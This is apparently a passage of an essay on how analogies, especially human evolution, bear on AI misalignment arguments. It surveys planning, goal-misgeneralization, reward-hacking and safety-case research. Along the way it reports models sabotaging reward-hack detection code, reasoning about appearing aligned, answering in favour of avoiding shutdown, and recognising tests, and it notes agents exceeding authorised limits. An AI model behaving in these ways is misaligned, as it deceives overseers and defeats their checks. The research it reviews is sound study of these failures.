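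Work on chess raises a different doubt. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess network, represents later moves of the best line when it chooses its next move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the analysis to longer lines and alternative moves. But in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move appeared midway through the network's computation, but the network ended up choosing a wrong one. The look-ahead still worked normally. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network's later layers increasingly favoured safer play. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from safer play, it recovered the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

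A network can therefore contain a working search that does not control the network's behavior. The daemon argument usually treats the trained system as one optimizer with one goal, but Leela is better described as a search competing with habits. Habits of caution could make such a system safer by restraining a search for something harmful, but other habits could just as well override a search for what the developers wanted.

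### Planning in language models

Language models are closer to the systems that people worry about, and the evidence of planning in them is more mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. Their simplest test is a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant".

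The researchers tested models from the Qwen-3 family. The smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. When the researchers switched off the internal features that represented the upcoming noun, models that had chosen "an" correctly did worse. When they amplified the same features in models that had failed, those models did much better.

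Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. In an earlier study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and found that a feature for "rabbit" controlled both the rhyme and the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen-3 models often settled on a rhyme sound early but seldom chose the preceding words to lead up to it. They consider such planning relevant to scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal, because a model that plans without writing anything down could evade people who monitor its written reasoning. They saw little complex planning of that kind, but planning improved with model size.

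*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows why such a count depends on the test. At the end of a couplet's first line, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the internal activity of large models in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched. These two models carried the information but did not use it, and relied on the last word of the first line instead.

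The three models all learned to predict text and all held the same readable information, but they differed in whether they used it. Anyone who had studied only Gemma and generalised to Llama would have been wrong, although the two have far more in common with each other than either has with natural selection. A planned rhyme is also a modest goal, since it matters only until the end of the line.

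### Unintended goals in trained systems

The best-known experiments on AI systems learning unintended goals date from 2021 and 2022. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran skilfully past it to the end. In another game, an agent had to collect keys to open chests. It was trained with few keys, and when the researchers made keys plentiful, it collected more than it could use.

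Like the invented maze network that headed for red objects, these agents had the kind of stray goal that people infer from the analogy with evolution. But the experimenters had made that goal indistinguishable from the intended one in training. The result shows that stray goals can arise, but it is little evidence of how often they arise when nobody sets them up. The failure also became rarer when the researchers placed the coin randomly in some training levels, so the outcome depended on something developers can change.

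*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds a case in which an agent learned the unintended goal of following another agent. It learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points.

None of these experiments established that the agents search the way the Sokoban network does. The daemon argument requires a single system that both plans and departs harmfully from its reward. The Sokoban network plans, but its departure is harmless. The CoinRun agent clearly departs from its reward, but it might be following learned habits such as "keep going right" without planning.

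Later experiments used language models and reward hacking, or getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. On its own, reward hacking is a failure of outer alignment, since the model does what training rewards. It becomes evidence about stray goals if learning to do it changes how the model behaves elsewhere.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a signal that means success, then trained it with rewards on real programming tasks from Anthropic where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began doing other things that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking,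 it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, roughly half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear aligned.

They then changed the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable there. It still cheated almost every time it could, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think this happened because models learn from human writing that cheating goes with other bad conduct, and permission to cheat breaks that association.

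This result supports one row of the comparison with evolution but weakens the case for using the comparison as people do. Both versions of the model earned high scores by cheating, so the scores did not determine how they would behave elsewhere, which fits the precise version of the argument. Their behavior elsewhere apparently depended on what the model had learned from text and on its instructions. Natural selection has no counterpart to either, so nobody could have derived the problem's cause or remedy from human evolution.

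Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, found that bad behavior spread in a similar way from milder training material. They trained models on about a thousand examples of gaming the score on harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. One model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then also gave answers about avoiding shutdown and ruling as a dictator. In both studies the researchers supplied the examples of cheating, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong.

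The changed instructions and the randomly placed coins are also evidence that people can correct such failures. Chen Yueh-Han and co-authors make a broader claim in the title of an August 2026 paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. If that is right, it counts against the view that trained systems will almost surely keep stray goals. It matters less for how often training produces such goals, and a method that works on known failures may not work on those nobody has noticed. In 2026 several laboratories also disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised limits, including by breaking into other organisations' systems. These incidents are only weak evidence about learned goals, because an agent that pursues its assigned task too single-mindedly may act in the same way.

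These experiments show that a trained system *can* have a stray goal, so we no longer need evolution to support that claim. How well they support the claim that trained systems *often will* have one depends on how typical the training setups were, which is a question about AI training that researchers can investigate by varying the setups.

### From today's models to later ones

We need another analogy to conclude anything about a future system from these results. Its source is a present model and its target is a later one. The relevance checklist applies to it as it did to the evolution analogy.

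In the r model, what we learn about the present model carries over to the later one with probability r, and otherwise tells us nothing. The later model's probability is therefore:

r × (new probability for the present model) + (1 − r) × (old probability).

A test that seems decisive for one model can leave us quite uncertain about the next. In the earlier calculation, a test raised the present model's probability of a stray goal from 0.30 to 0.81. If r is 0.5, the later model's probability rises to 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.30, or about 0.56. With r = 0.9 it would be 0.76, and with r = 0.1 it would be 0.35.

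There are good reasons to give present models a higher r than any other source. Developers train them with gradient descent, usually on human writing, and will probably train many later systems the same way. Researchers can also repeat an experiment, vary one thing at a time and look inside the model. Most importantly, they can partly measure r here, which nobody can do for evolution. They can treat an older model as the source and a newer one as the target, write down what they expect to carry over, and count how often it does. As a small example, Ma and Rui found that only one of the three largest models they compared used the rhyme information at the end of the line.

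The same closeness makes people overconfident, because they easily assume that what is true of this year's models will stay true. In the debate over Barnett's list of analogies, Steven Byrnes pointed out that people use the word "AI" for everything from hand-written rule systems to game-playing programs and language models. The shared name is little evidence that these systems are alike. He said that people often treat it as obvious that dangerous future systems will be especially similar to today's language models, when this is a hypothesis.

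Model size is one difference known to matter. A researcher who had tested only the two smallest Qwen-3 models would have found no successful choice of "an", and might have concluded that such models don't plan even one word ahead. Testing the 14-billion-parameter model would have proved this wrong. If a small model lacks an ability, that is weak evidence that a larger one lacks it too, particularly if the ability grows with scale.

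Later models may also be better at telling when people are testing them, which would make a pass weaker evidence. Suppose a model without a stray goal always passes a certain test, and a model with one passes 10% of the time. A pass then lowers a 30% probability of a stray goal to about 4%. If a later model with a stray goal can recognize the test and so passes 90% of the time, the same pass lowers the probability only to about 28%. These numbers illustrate the worry about deceptive alignment. A failure would still be informative, so as models become more capable, bad results may carry over to later systems better than good ones do.

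Because of these differences, anyone who cites the sabotage experiment as a forecast for future systems has to explain why later training would contain similar cheats and why developers would not use the known remedy. Those who cite the good behaviour of present models likewise have to explain why it would last as models become more capable and work unsupervised for longer.

### Arguing that a system is safe because a similar one was

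Companies and regulators may have to make this kind of inference whenever they decide whether to release a system. They can use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Cases* that six British industries use them, and describe how developers could write them for advanced AI.

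Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the arguments in them. One type is a textbook analogy, which concludes that X is safe because "System X is similar to System Y, which is safe". A related claim is that a new version is at least as safe as the last one on relevant tests. Developers often resort to such comparisons because they have no agreed way to measure safety in absolute terms.

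The argument form leaves out what made Y safe. Suppose Y is a chatbot that has never caused serious harm, and X is the same model with permission to run programs and send emails. The two may have identical parameters. But if Y was safe because it could only produce text for a person to read, the new permissions remove what made it safe. If Y was safe because it reliably refused harmful requests, the argument might still hold, but someone would need to check whether X also refuses to take harmful actions.

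Lee and colleagues found that many comparative claims also fail to establish the other premise, that Y is safe. Developers often compare a new system with people or software that nobody formally certified, without saying how safe that baseline is. The new system can then be no worse than Y and still be dangerous, because Y may be dangerous too.

A chain of such comparisons can hide a gradual decline. Suppose each version fails 5% more often than the one before, and the tests are too coarse to detect the difference. Every release passes as no worse than its predecessor, but after ten releases the failure rate is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times the original. Also comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline.

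Even a safety case about a single system can contain an analogy. Clymer and colleagues describe a "trustworthiness argument", in which developers show that a system behaved well in a wide range of evaluations and infer that it will continue to do so after release. The source of the analogy is the system under evaluation, and the target is the same system in use. Clymer and colleagues name two ways this inference can fail. Conditions may change, for instance because millions of users put more effort into making the system misbehave than the evaluators did. Or an input that causes a disaster may be too rare to appear in the evaluations but common enough to appear in use.

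MacDiarmid and colleagues observed a version of this failure. After they gave their cheating model standard safety training based on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in evaluations that resembled conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. An evaluator who had seen only the conversations could have listed many similarities between the tested system and the released one, since they were the same system, but would have missed the difference that mattered, which was the kind of task.

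Clymer and colleagues discuss another type of argument that relies less on good behaviour. To show that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, developers choose easier stand-in tasks, train the system specifically to do them, and check that it still fails. Without that training, a system that merely chose not to do a task might look unable to do it. The argument still assumes that any system able to cause the catastrophe could also do the stand-in tasks. Developers can state this assumption and experts can challenge it, which a vague claim that the system is "similar to Y" doesn't allow. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that auditors keep checking a safety case after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. For systems built on another company's model, this could mean repeating the tests whenever that company updates the model, because the system tested may no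 longer be the one in use.

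## What analogies are still worth using for

Researchers who can test an AI system don't much need analogies as evidence about it. But people also use analogies to refute sweeping claims, choose experiments, borrow methods and explain ideas. An analogy that is weak evidence can still be good enough for these purposes.

### Showing that something is possible

An analogy can refute a claim that something always or never happens. SilentCal, a LessWrong user, gives two examples in *The Correct Use of Analogy*. Robin Hanson had argued that because nobody can be rational about everything, people should save their rationality for the most important questions. SilentCal replied that rationality might be like weightlifting, where strength is limited but grows with use. The other example counters the claim that nobody can predict unprecedented runaway growth. The physicist Enrico Fermi predicted precisely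 when his nuclear pile would go supercritical, which is when its chain reaction would keep growing.

Neither reply needs the things it compares to be alike in many ways. Hanson's argument assumed that any limited capacity should be used only for important goals, and strength is a counterexample because it grows with use. Hanson therefore had to give a reason why rationality doesn't grow with use too, though the counterexample doesn't show that it does.

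Human evolution refutes the claim that enough selection for a result always produces a mind that wants that result. Citing it against a developer who claims only that training *usually* works is a misuse, because one case cannot show how often something happens.

### Suggesting what to test

Joseph Priestley wrote that analogy had helped with every discovery not made by accident. He may have exaggerated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but his own comparison of electrical force with gravity was a good example of analogy helping with a discovery.

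From an off-centre point inside a hollow shell, two equally narrow cones pointing in opposite directions each take in a patch of the shell. If one patch is three times as far away as the other, it has nine times the area. If the force weakens with the square of the distance, each part of the farther patch pulls one-ninth as hard, so the two patches cancel exactly. If the force weakened with the cube of the distance, each part would pull only 1/27 as hard, and the nearer patch would pull harder overall. The absence of electrical influence inside a charged sphere was therefore a good reason to test the inverse-square law before its many rivals. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured the force directly in 1785, and after that the law no longer needed support from the analogy with gravity.

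Darwin's comparison of natural selection with breeding played a similar role. Breeders change a breed by choosing which animals reproduce, so it was reasonable to ask whether the struggle for existence could have the same effect in nature.

An analogy worth using should lead to a test. If its supporters still cite it years later but have no results, it has stopped being useful. The comparison with evolution meets this standard to some extent. Hubinger and colleagues used it to describe how a trained system's goal could differ from its reward, and other researchers later trained agents in which this happened, such as one that ran past the coin it had been rewarded for reaching.

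### Borrowing a worked-out model

Sometimes people can borrow a whole method from the source. In 1637 René Descartes published a correspondence between geometry and algebra, which gave mathematicians a systematic way to handle geometrical problems they had long recognised as similar. In modern notation, to find where the line y = x + 1 meets a circle of radius 5 around the origin, one solves

x² + (x + 1)² = 25,

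which gives x = 3 or x = −4. A point is on the line exactly when it satisfies the line's equation, and the same is true of the circle, so the algebraic answer must also be the geometrical one.

No model that alignment researchers have borrowed fits AI this closely. In the discussion of Barnett's list of analogies, one commenter thought that comparing AI alignment to steering a rocket should not persuade anyone that humanity is doomed without better methods, since steering an object through space may have little in common with directing a process of thought. But the comparison points to a general class of control problems that come with specific assumptions. Researchers can ask which of these hold for an AI system, and the least plausible one shows where they need a different model.

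People misuse an analogy when they carry over expectations from it without checking them. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, a 2023 essay, argues that human learning is a better metaphor for deep learning than statistical learning is. The metaphor suggests that neural networks should benefit greatly from a curriculum, as pupils do, but the author had not yet seen a convincing demonstration of this.

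### Explaining an unfamiliar idea

SilentCal still remembers an abandoned model of the atom because people compared it to a plum pudding, with negative particles sitting in positive matter like raisins. As far as SilentCal knows, nobody used the comparison to argue that atoms must also contain something corresponding to cinnamon.

*Exposition and guidance by analogy* recommends comparing relations instead of things. For example, a teacher should say that light is a wave in the way that water waves are waves, not that light is like water. Pupils who know that a sound's loudness depends on the size of its waves and its pitch on their frequency can then learn that light's brightness depends on wave size and its colour on frequency. The comparison gives them no reason to conclude that light shares water's other properties, such as wetness.

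An explanation has failed if people use it to answer new questions and get them wrong. Bender, Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because they reproduce patterns from their training text without reference to meaning. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* accepts that the phrase describes the training objective, but tests the comparison on two versions of GPT-3. The larger version gave the correct next token a probability of roughly 17.7%, compared with 14% for the smaller one, so it was only slightly better at predicting text. But it got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, while the smaller one got 9.2%. Someone who relied on the parrot comparison would not have expected such a large difference in subtraction.

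### Guiding a research programme

An analogy can also shape what a field looks for. Nineteenth-century physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks spent years searching spectral lines for patterns like those in sound. A vibrating string has overtones at two, three and four times its lowest frequency, but the first four visible lines of hydrogen have frequencies of 1, 1.35, 1.51 and 1.6 times the lowest, and the later lines in the series crowd together below 1.8 times. Quantum theory eventually explained this spacing by showing that each line corresponds to the difference between two energies of the atom.

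In 1871 the physicist George Johnstone Stoney kept the analogy by matching three of hydrogen's spectral lines to the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of a vibration that nobody had observed. His arithmetic was correct, but because he could choose from such large numbers, the match is far less impressive than a simple ratio of two to one would be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways such a programme can end. Two fields may become one, as with geometry and algebra. The analogy may break down, as this one did, but still be useful because new discoveries stand out against what researchers had expected. Or it may become entrenched, so that researchers "construct… data that conform to it". Researchers can guard against entrenchment by writing down beforehand what result would make them give up the analogy.

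### Whether to give analogies up

Barnett wants people who discuss AI risk to use far fewer analogies and to argue from concrete evidence and detailed models. He accepts analogies for explaining a concept or conveying a picture, but thinks they generally make bad arguments.

Thane Ruthenis answered that people can avoid analogies only by speaking purely in provable mathematics. Stating an analogy openly at least shows what the speaker is assuming, so others can quickly find the weak point. An implied analogy is worse, because it can pass for a technical argument. Ruthenis also asked for a message about AI risk that was short, vivid, clear to the public and free of analogies, and doubted that anyone could write one. Barnett replied that he could criticise the use of analogies without first offering a complete model.

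Another commenter applied the criticism to Barnett's own forecast, which he had called a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". The commenter thought "straightforward" was itself a metaphor, and that Barnett had not explained his reasoning. This is a fair objection to the forecast, but it supports Barnett's general demand for detailed models, since such a model would have to explain why the trends should continue.

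Others cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who holds that nobody can think without analogies. *Surfaces and Essences*, his book with Emmanuel Sander, treats concepts and analogies as the same phenomenon. A commenter on SilentCal's post found this claim meaningless, because whether two phenomena count as the same depends on how finely one divides them. Even if Hofstadter is right, people can use an analogy to think of a hypothesis without offering it as a reason to believe the hypothesis.

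A more practical objection is that people who have to justify every analogy will mostly stop using them, even when one would help. Barnett did not ask for a ban, but a strong enough expectation that people justify their analogies could have much the same effect.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that weak analogies also make bad explanations. It accuses people of wanting to "have it both ways" by presenting evolution as an accurate way to think about AI training, then calling it an evocative metaphor when it turns out to be inaccurate.

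An analogy can help explain a modest claim even when it can't explain a stronger conclusion that it doesn't support. Water waves help explain what it means for light to be a wave, even though light doesn't need a medium. Humans who understand genetic fitness but don't pursue it help explain what it would mean for an AI to understand its developers' aims but not share them. That explanation is accurate whether such AIs turn out to be common or rare.

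The author also concedes in a footnote that playing fifty hours of *Kerbal Space Program*, a game about flying rockets, is a good way to get a feel for how they move. Similarly, alignment researchers can now show people the agent running past the coin to explain how a system can learn the wrong goal, and don't need to mention evolution.

### Intuition pump or proof

One defender of the evolution comparison used it as an intuition pump, an example that prompts people to see a point without proving it. In this view, thinking about evolution helps people notice features of AI training that make misalignment more likely. They can then forget about evolution and reason about AI directly. The defender agreed that it is a poor argument by itself to say that AIs will be misaligned with their objectives because humans are misaligned with evolution.

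A writer who uses the analogy to evolution only as an intuition pump should be just as confident in the conclusion without it. *AGI Ruin* fails this test because it cites humans as evidence.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expected evidence and found "vague theoretical arguments", illustrated with long parables and analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the parables and analogies are meant as illustrations, not evidence. But this helps only if readers treat them that way, and experiments on metaphors give some reason to doubt that they do.

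### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. For some, crime was a beast preying on the city, and for others it was a virus infecting it. The statistics were the same. People who read about a beast were more likely to suggest catching and jailing criminals, while those who read about a virus were more likely to suggest reducing poverty and improving education. Four more experiments varied the design:

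| Experiment | Participants | How the metaphor appeared | Effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 485 | in several vivid phrases | yes |
| 2 | 347 | as one word in the first sentence | yes |
| 3 | 312 | as a word people saw before the report, but not in it | no |
| 4 | 185 | as in experiment 2, but people chose an issue to investigate | yes |
| 5 | 190 | as in experiment 4, but in the last sentence | no |

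The third experiment suggests that the words "beast" and "virus" have no effect unless they describe crime. The fifth suggests that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what they read after it. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, participants generally pointed to the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the metaphor also affected which solutions people chose from a list, and that very few thought it had played an important part in their decision.

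*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments that found no such effect. The researchers added a neutral version that called crime "a problem". They also wrote versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could have reinforced either metaphor. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

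The first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. The fourth was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, which the researchers calculated would take at least 967 participants. It found no effect either.

In reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, reported that public opinion on crime had shifted and that the metaphors still influenced people in two new experiments. They stressed that such research needs up-to-date measures of opinion and carefully controlled materials. Together, the studies suggest that a single metaphor has at most a modest effect, which depends on the wording and the audience.

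None of these experiments tested whether readers can tell an illustration from evidence. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same abstract argument about AI training, adding human evolution for one group, labeled as an illustration, and asking both how likely misalignment is. If the second group gave higher probabilities, the label would not have been enough to stop the analogy from influencing them. Asking readers whether evolution had influenced them would be less reliable, since participants in the crime studies were mostly unaware of the metaphor's influence. Until this is tested, it seems prudent to give the direct argument first and the analogy afterwards.

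### Analogies in law and policy

Lawyers and officials often have to decide which existing category a new technology belongs to, so they can hardly avoid analogies. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a tool, a weapon and the new electricity. Each draws attention to different policies. In the United States, for example, a law called Section 230 protects online services from liability for what their users post. A company might share some of that protection if its chatbot counts as a kind of search engine, but it might be liable for the chatbot's false statements if the chatbot counts as a creator of content.

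Maas writes that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This is reasonable for a choice between legal categories, but many analogies also rely on facts. In one group of copyright cases, the plaintiffs called image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training images. Critics replied that the models store no such copies, and if they are right, that part of the argument is wrong.

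Legal analogies work best when the court says which feature matters. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable after a woman became ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, because the manufacturer could foresee such harm and she had no chance to inspect the drink. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The lift case shared the feature on which the first decision depended, even though a lift is not much like a bottle of ginger beer.

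### A rule for writers

*Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* suggests replacing "AI is like X" with "this aspect of AI is like X". Writers can go further by saying what the analogy is meant to show, naming the mechanism, stating the main difference and saying what evidence would replace the analogy. For human evolution, the result might read:

People who understand that natural selection favoured reproduction still use contraception. This shows that a mind can understand the standard that shaped it without wanting to meet it. Selection responds to results, not motives, and AI training also responds to results. But early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, while an AI can learn what its developers want before its training ends, so humans are a poor guide to how often training will fail this way. Experiments that vary when a system learns about its objective would be a better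 guide.
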